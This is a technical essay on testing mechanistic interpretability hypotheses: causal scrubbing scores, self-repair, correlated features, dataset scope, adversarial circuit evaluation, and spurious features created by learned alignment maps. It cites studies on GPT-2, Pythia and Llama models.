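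Something like this happened with GPT-2. The intact model's average logit difference between the two names was 3.56. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive one that had no negative heads and no backup heads (which take over when the name movers fail). The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the intact model, while the fuller circuit was off by 0.46. They set the heads outside each circuit to average values, so these aren't causal scrubbing scores, but anyone judging by the match alone would have chosen the circuit that omits known components. The naive circuit's weakness showed up when they removed the same group of heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model often kept working much better than the circuit.

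Harmful components also appear in other tasks. In character counting, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that the final multilayer perceptron suppresses about 7.5% of the probability of the correct answer. *Failure by Interference* found that models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes in balancing parentheses when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. In both cases, a hypothesis that included only the components promoting the correct answer would predict better performance than the network has.

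However, a negative contribution isn't always a sign of an inhibitory mechanism. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studied what pushes down the losing token when a model chooses between two. It found that thousands of components contribute, and that they push down an arbitrary token in much the same way. A checker who counted every negative contribution as a missing mechanism would reject nearly every explanation.

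### When removing a component changes nothing

The most direct check is to ablate each part that the hypothesis treats as unimportant while the rest of the network runs normally. This works well in the interference example, where resampling s alone raises the loss from 4 to 6. Resampling e₁ alone lowers it from 4 to 2, and a checker who sees an improvement like that should also look for a missing correlation.

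In trained networks, removing an important component may have little effect because other components compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads replaced them, and the negative heads lowered the logit difference less than before. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of this self-repair to the two negative heads. These heads suppress a name that the model is about to predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

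Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had made the model robust in this way. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used resampling ablation on individual heads in the model Pythia-1B and found partial self-repair for many heads in later layers.

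*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats this as a general weakness of testing causes by intervention. If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, removing only one changes nothing, so an interpreter could describe each as unimportant.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage self-repair can hide. They tested the same kind of sentence on six sizes of Pythia model, removing heads that together contributed about 0.8 to the logit difference. They then repeated the test with the main backup and suppression heads held at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal.

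| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responses held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing helpful heads slightly improved the result, so a hypothesis that left them out could score just above 100%. Holding the responses fixed revealed most of the damage, so it seems like a useful addition to ordinary ablation. But holding some heads fixed also affects whatever comes after them, and in the 2.8-billion-parameter model this made the fall twice as large as the contribution removed.

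The larger models compensated less, partly because they had less suppression to remove. The heads that suppress the logit difference reduced it by about 25% in the smallest model and about 5% in the largest. This is mildly encouraging for people checking hypotheses about large models, but the experiment covered only one task and zeroed heads instead of resampling them.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that such heads matter only after an ablation, which might otherwise justify leaving them out of a hypothesis. In four language models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the signal in the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, and measured how 81 smaller components responded. As the signal weakened, the contribution of 52 of them to the right verdict grew roughly in proportion. The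 researchers concluded that these components oppose the signal all the time, and that ablation merely releases the opposition. They chose the 81 components for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so 52 out of 81 isn't an estimate for components in general.

Their experiments also show that the size of a resampling intervention depends on which input happens to supply the replacement. Replacing a neuron's value on a true statement with its value on another true statement may barely change its signal, while a value from a false statement may reverse it. A checker should choose some replacements that reverse the feature in question and look at those results separately.

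### Testing parts in both directions and in groups

A component's effect can depend heavily on what the other components are doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) returned to the GPT-2 circuit and replaced activations with those from prompts containing three unrelated names. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit added 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit was intact, but pushed it 1.08 towards the wrong name when the circuit's activations were replaced. Because the same heads can help in the intact network and harm in the scrubbed one, the checker can't draw up a fixed list of harmful components.

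The results for single heads also depended on the direction of the test. Removing one name mover from the intact model lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while restoring its original activation in a model running on the altered prompt raised the difference by 2.58. Ablation alone would therefore have made this head look nearly nine times less important. Restoring heads that detect the repeated name, however, had almost no effect, because those heads only help when later heads can use their signal. A checker should therefore ablate each omitted part in the intact network and also restore it in the scrubbed one.

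Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 small networks that researchers had compiled from programs to test interpretability methods. A check that works on such networks may do much worse on trained networks.

Some omissions only show up when the checker removes several parts at once. One backup head contributed 0.05 in the intact model but 0.31 once the name movers were disabled. The 118 heads outside the circuit form 6,903 pairs, which is a manageable number of tests for a small model. But there are more than 10³⁵ possible groups of all sizes, too many to test.

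Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same groups of heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Random groups and groups with a common function produced only small differences, which suggested that it was. They then built groups one head at a time, choosing each head to make the difference as large as possible, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these groups mixed heads with different functions, so a checker who tried only groups with a common function would probably have missed them.

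## Choosing the inputs on which the hypothesis is tested

A mistake in the hypothesis can lower the score only if some input in the dataset exposes it, and the interpreter usually supplies the dataset. The checks on omitted components have the same weakness, since a component that matters only in unusual sentences will look unimportant if the dataset contains no such sentences.

### Features that occur together

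Suppose a network detects feature A, the interpreter believes it detects feature B, and the two always occur together in the dataset. Both features then group the inputs in the same way, so the two hypotheses get the same score. Redwood Research listed this among the method's limits and described it as a common way for a hypothesis to be partly correct, saying that how much this matters depends on how reliable the explanation has to be.

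A false hypothesis can pass even when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose features A and B are each present on half the inputs and agree on 99% of them, and the network always outputs correctly whether A is present. The false hypothesis is that it outputs whether B is present, so scrubbing replaces each input with another that has the same value of B. The output is wrong whenever exactly one of the two inputs is an exception to the correlation, which happens 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98% of the time. Shuffled labels give an error rate of 50%, so loss recovered is about 96%, enough to pass a 95% threshold. On a dataset where A and B are independent, the same hypothesis would score 0%.

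More data of the same kind doesn't help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples with three handwritten digits each, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape on 26% of the edits. Labels based on hue differed from the shape labels equally often. They also prove that, for a learner that sees only such data, the worst-case error on interventions has a lower bound that doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows.

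### Functions that agree on a small domain

Two different calculations can give the same answers on a limited range of inputs. For digits from 1 to 9, "a exceeds b" and "a² exceeds b²" agree on all 81 pairs. For whole numbers from −9 to 9, they disagree on 171 of the 361 pairs. In 162 of these, a and b have a negative sum. For example, −2 exceeds −5, but 4 doesn't exceed 25. In the other nine, a is positive and b is its negative.

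If the network checks whether a exceeds b, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether a² exceeds b², loss recovered is 100% on the narrow range. On the wide range, pairs with the same answer to "does a² exceed b²?" are almost evenly split on whether a exceeds b, so scrubbing is nearly as bad as shuffling the labels, and loss recovered falls to about 0.2%.

The domain also determines how the interpreter may rewrite the network, because the rewritten graph only has to match the original on inputs in the dataset. In an extreme case that Redwood Research pointed out, the graph includes the loss and the network makes no mistakes on the dataset. The graph's output is then always zero, so the interpreter may replace the whole computation with a constant zero. A single input in the dataset with a nonzero loss would rule this out.

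Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found a similar problem in a trained network. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small to answer "true" if two conditions both held or if a third did. They then used interchange interventions to look for a place in the network that represented the final answer. An interchange intervention sets part of the network to its value on a second input and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. At one early location, about 78% of these predictions were correct.

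To see why it wasn't higher, they split the inputs into two regions, one where almost every pair could be interchanged successfully and one containing the rest. For most inputs in the first region, the first two conditions didn't both hold, so the final answer matched the third condition. A feature that tracked only the third condition would therefore appear to track the final answer. An interpreter who tested only inputs from this region could have reported a nearly perfect result for a false claim.

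### Claims that permit no swaps

A hypothesis can also pass because no two inputs in the dataset agree exactly on the relevant feature, so there is nothing to swap. Redwood Research gave the example of a claim about web text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text, so it can only be replaced with itself.

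Suppose the dataset has 1,000 different prompts and the network always gives the right answer. The interpreter proposes a feature that has nothing to do with the answer. The table gives the expected score for several ways the feature could divide the prompts.

| How the feature divides the prompts | Prompts with a swap partner | Entropy added by swaps | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 500 | 100% | 9.0 bits | 0.2% |
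| 100 groups of 10 | 100% | 3.3 bits | 10% |
| 500 pairs | 100% | 1.0 bit | 50% |
| 1 group of 500, and 500 unique prompts | 50% | 4.5 bits | 50% |
| 10 pairs, and 980 unique prompts | 2% | 0.02 bits | 99% |
| 1,000 unique prompts | 0% | 0 bits | 100% |

The feature is irrelevant in every row. The scores differ because the algorithm can draw the original prompt as its own replacement, which happens half the time when two prompts share a feature value and every time when a prompt's value is unique. The last row could represent a claim as detailed as "this activation represents the exact wording of the prompt". No swap could refute that claim, although it seems to commit the interpreter to a great deal.

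The middle columns show two diagnostics that a checker can compute without running the network. One is the share of prompts with a swap partner, meaning another prompt with the same value. The other is the entropy that the swaps add, which measures how uncertain the replacement is. For a single feature, this entropy is the average of log₂(group size) over all prompts. Redwood Research proved that, in general, the joint entropy of all the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information that each of its nodes discards.

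A checker needs to know both how many prompts have a partner and the average entropy of the swaps. With 500 pairs, every prompt has a partner, but the swaps add only one bit of entropy. With one large group and 500 unique prompts, the average entropy is high even though half the dataset is untested. Forbidding a prompt from replacing itself would lower the score for the 500 pairs to about 0%, but it can't help with unique prompts, which have no other replacement. The simplest policy is to leave unique prompts out of the score and report how many there were.

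Continuous features cause the same problem by accident. If a component represents a length measured to six decimal places, probably no two inputs will match exactly. Redwood Research experimented with a generalised version of the algorithm in which a hypothesis specifies how likely each swap is, so that nearly equal values can replace each other, but reported several unresolved conceptual problems with it. Rounding is easier, but the checker should choose how much to round, because rounding too finely will again make every input unique.

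### A budget for entropy

Redwood Research tentatively proposed a limit on how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy, but it had no settled answer on how to encourage specific explanations. In the example above, replacing each prompt with a random one would add log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of entropy. A feature that splits the prompts into two equal groups reduces this by 1 bit, and a feature with a different value for every prompt reduces it by all 10. With a limit of 3 bits, an interpreter could use a feature with up to eight equally common values, so only the first row of the table would be allowed.

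It is hard to say how large the budget should be. If a network copies one of 100 equally common names to its output, a correct explanation must preserve the name, which takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, the same amount that the irrelevant feature in the second row preserves. A false explanation may need to preserve very little, as with the hash game, where the false hypothesis preserved only one bit. A budget therefore does little against false claims, though it is useful against empty ones.

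It also matters whether the checker applies the budget to the total entropy or to each node. Each separately sampled piece of the network adds up to 10 bits of entropy here. If only the total counted, an interpreter could make up for a feature that permits no swaps by dividing an unimportant component into several pieces. A separate limit for each node would prevent this.

### Random draws and new variants

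The checker can remedy a narrow dataset by drawing inputs from a wider population. This would immediately expose the claim about squares, but random draws are less likely to find rare exceptions. If a hypothesis fails on one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the checker needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Researchers can also easily underestimate how wide the population of inputs should be. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter of the prompts. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models, then tested it on other variants of the same task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant.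 Only one of the two circuits did so in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Even the wording of the prompts can matter. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small across different prompt templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group barely overlapped with those from the other.

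Mixing several kinds of input into one dataset doesn't fully solve this. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit on an even mixture of arithmetic and box questions and found one that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, roughly matching or beating the specialised circuits. But 15% of its connections occurred only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. It was mostly two mechanisms in one circuit, which neither a high score on the mixture nor separate scores for each task would have revealed. The sign was that the circuit found on each task failed on the other, so a checker should cross-test explanations fitted to each variant as well as scoring the combined one.

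*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against small changes in the dataset. The procedure searches for a circuit on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the components that almost always turn up. If it deletes each example with 90% probability and requires 95% consistency, the formula guarantees, up to a small statistical risk, that no combination of five additions, deletions or substitutions would change the decision on a certified component. In image models, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on shifted data than ordinary ones.

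This protects well against an interpreter who adds a few convenient examples. It wouldn't help if all 1,000 examples shared the same correlation, because changing five of them would leave the correlation almost intact. The guarantee applies to a search procedure, so the checker has to be able to rerun the search and can't use the guarantee to certify a finished hypothesis whose origin is unknown.

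### Inputs made for the purpose

If a feature has no swap partners, the checker can create some. In the web-text example, one could keep the names at their six positions and write new text around them. Redwood Research noted that the lack of partners stops being a problem once one can produce matching inputs without searching the dataset. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes related purpose-built inputs. For each variable in a hypothesised algorithm, it has pairs of prompts, with the answer the algorithm would give if that variable took its value from the second prompt.

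A correct hypothesis can fail on generated inputs. A commenter on Redwood Research's original post asked about testing swaps that ought to change the network's behaviour, and was told that this might be a good idea but could take the network so far from its usual inputs that even a correct explanation would fail. Random text around six fixed names carries the same risk. A sensible precaution is to run the intact network on the new inputs first and keep only the kinds on which it still shows the behaviour being explained. The checker should also write the inputs, or at least the program that generates them, because an interpreter could produce thousands and submit only the ones that pass.

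The most efficient inputs are those on which rival explanations make different predictions. Khanzadeh and colleagues' algorithm starts with a set of candidate explanations that fit all the existing data and looks for a permitted intervention on which at least two disagree. It then carries out the intervention, discards the candidates that predicted the result wrongly, and repeats until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention. For the image classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. If the true explanation was among the original candidates, those that remain are guaranteed to predict the network's behavior correctly on all permitted interventions.

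That condition is a serious limitation when the interpreter supplies the candidates. The researchers tested networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and some of the resulting guarantees were void with nothing to indicate it. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of these void guarantees. A checker should therefore combine targeted tests with some random ones, because random tests don't depend on anyone having thought of the right alternative.

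### Searching for the worst inputs

A checker can also look for the inputs on which an explanation does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits this way. The first, from Wang and colleagues, completes sentences with the right name. The second predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the third completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year.

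For each task, they took 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 inputs to supply replacement activations, and tested all one million pairs. They resampled everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
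| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases looked harmless. In one, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers guessed that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases had the same replacement input, one with a parameter called "file", which the circuit tended to predict even where it didn't belong. The year circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

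One could object that the test was harsher than the ones the circuits were designed for. In the original name task, for instance, the replacement sentence always had the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replied that the place and object have no role in the published explanation, so changing them should be harmless. This is a good reply, because an interpreter who calls something irrelevant should expect the checker to vary it. When they repeated the test with the original restrictions, the circuits did better on average, but the worst case for names was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

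By contrast, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that the published name circuit gave the same answer as the model 99.00% of the time. That test used 100 held-out prompts with three replacement inputs each and measured agreement on answers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, it shows that a circuit with known failures can score well on average.

The 2024 study took the worst of a random sample, so it isn't a true worst-case search either. The researchers calculated that with 1,049 independent draws, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A similar bound on the true 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 draws. No such sample can bound the maximum. The name sentences also contained only eight different objects, and the researchers suspected that the circuit might do very badly on others.

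Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They run a copy of the circuit alongside the full network on the same input. A verification program tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input within a small distance of a given image. In four image-recognition tasks, circuits selected by testing on samples met this standard only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time. Circuits selected with the verifier always met it and were only slightly larger.

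They ran a similar test on the replacement activations. Circuits selected with activations set to zero or to their average stayed accurate across the whole permitted range of replacements in only 33% to 63% of cases, again compared with 100% for the verified circuits.

For these small networks, a proof can rule out rare exceptions near the chosen images, which no amount of sampling could do. But each proof covers only slight variations on those images, and somebody still has to choose the images. The method is also slow. Finding a verified circuit for one set of small colour photographs took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling. Current verifiers can't handle large language models, so anyone testing a hypothesis about one still has to rely on searches that may miss exceptions.

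### Does failure on other inputs refute the claim?

An interpreter might object that much of this testing is irrelevant. A causal scrubbing hypothesis explains a network's average behaviour on a particular dataset, so failure on a different dataset doesn't refute it. For digits from 1 to 9, comparing a with b gives the same answer as comparing their squares, even though the answers can differ for negative numbers. The results on task variants also suggest that networks use different mechanisms for different inputs, so a hypothesis that fails on sentences about kisses may still hold for sentences about computers.

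This is right about outputs but less convincing for claims about mechanisms. The claim "the network squares both numbers" can be false even for digits from 1 to 9, although testing on those digits alone can't show it. If the same components also process negative numbers, their behaviour there is evidence about what they do with positive ones. The interpreter may answer that different components handle negative numbers, but the checker can test that further claim by ablating the components in both ranges.

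An interpreter who wants to make a limited claim should state the limits before the test, in terms that let other people decide whether a new input falls within them. An example is "sentences in this template with one of these eight objects", rather than "the sentences in this file". Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the region where a hypothesis works. This is a useful way to find such limits, but it would also let an interpreter remove every input that the hypothesis gets wrong and present the rest as its intended scope. If the interpreter narrows the scope after a failure, the checker should treat the result as a new hypothesis and test it on fresh inputs, which also guard against hypotheses that passed by luck.

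The stated scope also has to cover the intended use. If the explanation only needs to predict how a network handles ordinary requests, a random sample of those requests and a bound on a high percentile may be enough. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso describe a more demanding case, in which developers edit a reward model (a network that scores another model's behaviour during training) to match human values better. Training may then steer the other model towards situations where the edit fails, however rare they are in ordinary data, so a good average on representative inputs is weak evidence for this use.

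## Limiting how the network is matched to the hypothesis

Even if the checker chooses the inputs well, the result also depends on which part of the network the interpreter pairs with each node of the interpretation. Much of the interpreter's freedom in choosing these pairs comes from the rule that lets them replace the network's graph with any extensionally equal one.

Researchers need some of this freedom. A neuron that squares c·x₁ + d·x₂ outputs c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂. An interpreter can write the three terms as separate nodes, match the first to x₁ and the second to x₂, and treat the third as interference. Redwood Research proposed this approach for neurons with several roles, and acknowledged that it makes the explanation as large as the network would be if each neuron had only one role. Another common rewrite merges several nodes that together compute one feature.

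In rewrites like these, the values in the new graph still come from the network. But the rule also allows a lookup table, or a program that gets the same answers by a different method. If the interpreter substitutes such a program, the swaps take place inside the program, and the score is no longer evidence about how the network works.

### Why "this part sorts" always passes

Suppose part of a network puts three different digits in order, and the hypothesis describes this part with a single node, "sorts the list". Causal scrubbing may replace the part's output only with its output on another list that has the same sorted version. The two outputs are identical whichever algorithm the part uses, so every method of sorting scores 100%. This pass is valid because the hypothesis only concerns the result, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence about the steps.

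To test a claim about the steps, the interpreter has to assign each step to its own node. Suppose the network sorts three digits by insertion, with P putting the first two in order and Q inserting the third. An interpreter who thinks it works by selection might claim that P finds the smallest of the three digits and Q combines it with the original list. Scrubbing then gives Q the value of P on another list with the same smallest digit. If the original list is 4, 7, 2 and the other is 2, 9, 5, Q receives "2, 9" from P, inserts the original third digit and returns 2, 2, 9. Over all lists of three different digits, the scrubbed network is right 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% after shuffling. Loss recovered is about 7%, compared with 100% for the correct claim about P.

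This works only if P is a real activation in the original network. The interpreter could rewrite the graph as a selection sort, which the rules allow because the outputs are the same. Node P in the new graph does find the smallest digit, so the false hypothesis now scores 100%. Splitting a claim into steps therefore makes it testable only if the checker also requires each node to represent something the original network computes.

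Even then, scrubbing cannot distinguish some pairs of algorithms. A network could decide whether a + b is even by adding the numbers first, or by checking separately whether each is odd. The hypothesis that A passes on only whether a is odd will score 100% in both cases, since replacing one odd number with another, such as 3 with 7, never changes the answer. Scrubbing can show which information the later steps depend on, but not the form in which they receive it.

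### A function plus a remainder

Another permitted rewrite splits an activation into φ(x), a function the interpreter proposes, and a remainder, the difference between the activation and φ(x). The interpreter then claims that only φ(x) matters, and scrubbing replaces the remainder with the one from another input.

Redwood Research used this rewrite in its work on induction. The simple account recovered only 35% of the loss, and refinements raised this to 86%. One refinement concerned three heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word. The team set φ to what these heads would output if they attended only to the current position. This choice is reasonable because φ comes from the network's own weights.

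The rules don't require that, however. They allow any φ, including one that the network could never compute. Redwood Research expected a bad φ to leave a remainder that was "large in important ways", so that resampling it would hurt performance. This isn't always true. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions with an activation of +1 or −1, both answers are equally common, and it is right 60% of the time. The interpreter sets φ to +100 when the correct answer is yes and −100 when it is no. Scrubbing adds φ for the current question to the remainder from another question, with two possible results:

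- If the other question has the opposite answer, the total is close to +200 or −200, always with the correct sign.
- If it has the same answer, the hundreds cancel and leave the network's answer to the other question, which is right 60% of the time.

The scrubbed network is right 80% of the time, and loss recovered is 300%. A checker would notice a score that high, but the interpreter can lower it by making φ less accurate. If φ follows a rule that is right on 69% of questions, and whose mistakes are independent of the network's, the score is about 102% and the hypothesis passes, even though the network doesn't use the rule.

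The trick depends on φ being a hundred times as large as the activation it is supposed to explain. If the checker sets the scale by ordinary least squares, the best multiple of the correct answer is 0.2. The remainder then contains nearly all of the activation, so the scrubbed network effectively outputs the answer to a different question. The score falls to 0%. A checker who allows this kind of rewrite should therefore fit the scale of φ independently and reject any remainder that varies more than the original activation.

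### Learned alignment maps

Researchers usually find the directions a feature occupies in an activation by training an alignment map, an invertible function that converts activations into coordinates that can be matched to an algorithm's variables. To swap a variable between two inputs, they apply the map to both activations, exchange the coordinates assigned to that variable, and apply the inverse. The network then continues from the altered activation.

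*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation of the activations until interchange interventions produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of these interventions after which the network gives the predicted output.

Rotations are a choice, and nothing in the definition of an alignment map requires them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps the test becomes empty. For any network and any algorithm, there is a map with perfect interchange accuracy, provided that five conditions hold:

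- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would make the network produce any given output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain most of the result. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the inputs from them, look up the algorithm's output after the swap, and write an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the interpreter attributes to the network.

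These conditions aren't very demanding. The paper proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the names in the sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With a reversible neural network as the map, interchange accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so they didn't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and the result goes beyond what the theorem covers. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model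 gives its own untrained answer. The right answers appear only when a swap is made, which is good evidence that the map supplies them.

A flexible map can also hide where a network stores its information. In another experiment, a small network computed whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, interchange accuracy for the variable representing whether a pair was equal dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variable was no longer easy to access there. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so an interpreter could have assigned the variable to any of them.

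However, none of the maps got above about 50% accuracy on the hypothesis that the small network copies its first input, probably because the maps were too small. In the name task, accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A perfect map exists, but a search on limited data may not find one that works on new inputs.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can cause this trouble. They identified a kind of false feature that a linear map can create by joining two directions that the network doesn't connect. One direction separates inputs into two classes, and the other steers the output.

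Their main example is a deliberately absurd hypothesis that a language model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". A competent model chooses according to whether the subject is singular or plural. But the activations probably contain a direction that separates "man" from "woman", and another that controls the number of the verb. The map reads the first and writes to the second, so swapping the "gender" coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man makes the verb plural.

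Some numbers show when this is possible. Suppose the gender coordinate is between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men. All the subjects are singular, so the verb coordinate is always −3. The model writes a singular verb when this coordinate is below −1 and a plural verb when it is above 1. The map has to multiply a difference in gender by some factor before adding it to the verb coordinate:

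- A swap from a woman to a man changes the gender coordinate by at least 1.8 and has to move the verb coordinate by more than 4, from −3 to above 1. The factor must therefore be more than about 2.2.
- A swap between two men, or between two women, changes the gender coordinate by at most 0.2 and must not move the verb coordinate by 2 or more. The factor must therefore be less than 10.

A factor of 3 meets both requirements. With typical values of 1 and −1, a woman's gender coordinate moves the man's verb coordinate from −3 to 3, and the verb becomes plural. The theorem in *Parasite Features* is a general version of this calculation. If both directions exist and don't coincide, a suitable linear map exists whenever

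gap / spread > (max + steering threshold) / (2 × separation threshold).

The gap is the smallest distance between any verb coordinate and the steering threshold of 1, which here is a distance of 2. The spread is the largest difference in gender coordinate within a class (0.2), and max is the largest absolute value of the verb coordinate (3). The separation threshold is 0.9. The condition here is 10 > 2.2, so it holds comfortably. It doesn't depend on whether the network itself ever connects the two directions.

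A rotation can't amplify differences in this way. If it combines two perpendicular directions equally, it adds only half the difference in gender to the verb coordinate, moving it from −3 to −2 and leaving the verb singular. But if the gender coordinates were 5 and −5, the same rotation would move the verb coordinate to 2, and the verb would change. Rotations are therefore safer, but the same problem can still occur, and the paper proves a second theorem along these lines.

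### From verbs to arithmetic

Sutter and colleagues found the gender feature in Pythia-1B after training on 400 pairs of sentences, which took about two minutes per layer. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two of the coordinates. This example is harmless in practice because nobody would propose the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also easy to refute without any swaps, since the unaltered model doesn't write "The woman next to the counter are".

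Their second example is a hypothesis that a researcher might well believe, that a language model carries the one when it adds. People do this when they add 27 and 64, carrying a one from the units to the tens, and the benchmark *MIB* includes the carry as a plausible variable. If a model uses it, replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

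The researchers give three reasons to think that this feature is a parasite too. The first comes from moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recording how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along that diagonal didn't change the answer. Moving them along the other diagonal changed it by ten. When the researchers repeated this for subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the inputs lay in the regions that produced the corresponding outputs.

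They also removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. So the model's addition hardly depends on the plane, even though one can use it to control the answer. The drop of 0.3 points is larger than the variation of 0.13 points among the random planes, though, so the plane may contribute slightly. The researchers acknowledge that other components might also have compensated for its removal.

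The third piece of evidence is the most convincing. When the same search was rerun with the carry required to change the answer by some other number, from 1 to 9, it succeeded for every number, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A carry can't change a sum by seven, so a high score for ten means very little. The model may still represent the carry, perhaps in a nonlinear form, but this search gives no reason to think it found that representation.

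### The dispute over subspace illusions

Parasite features generalise an earlier and more contested finding. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The disconnected direction differs between inputs, but it has no effect on later parts of the network. The dormant direction can change the output, but it has the same value on all the relevant inputs.

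Suppose the disconnected coordinate is 10 on input A and −10 on input B, and the dormant coordinate is 0 on both. An interpreter swaps the activation along the diagonal, v = (disconnected + dormant)/√2, from A into B. This adds (p_A − p_B)v to B's activation, where p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations on v. Since p_A − p_B = 20/√2, the swap adds 10 to each coordinate, and B changes from (−10, 0) to (0, 10). The first coordinate has no effect on later layers, but the 10 in the second does. The output therefore changes as if the network had used the feature, although neither input activates this route on its own.

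Geiger and colleagues note that a direction with the same value on every input can steer a network, even though swapping its value between inputs does nothing. A dormant direction like this would therefore normally fail an interchange test, but it can pass if it is attached to a direction that does vary.

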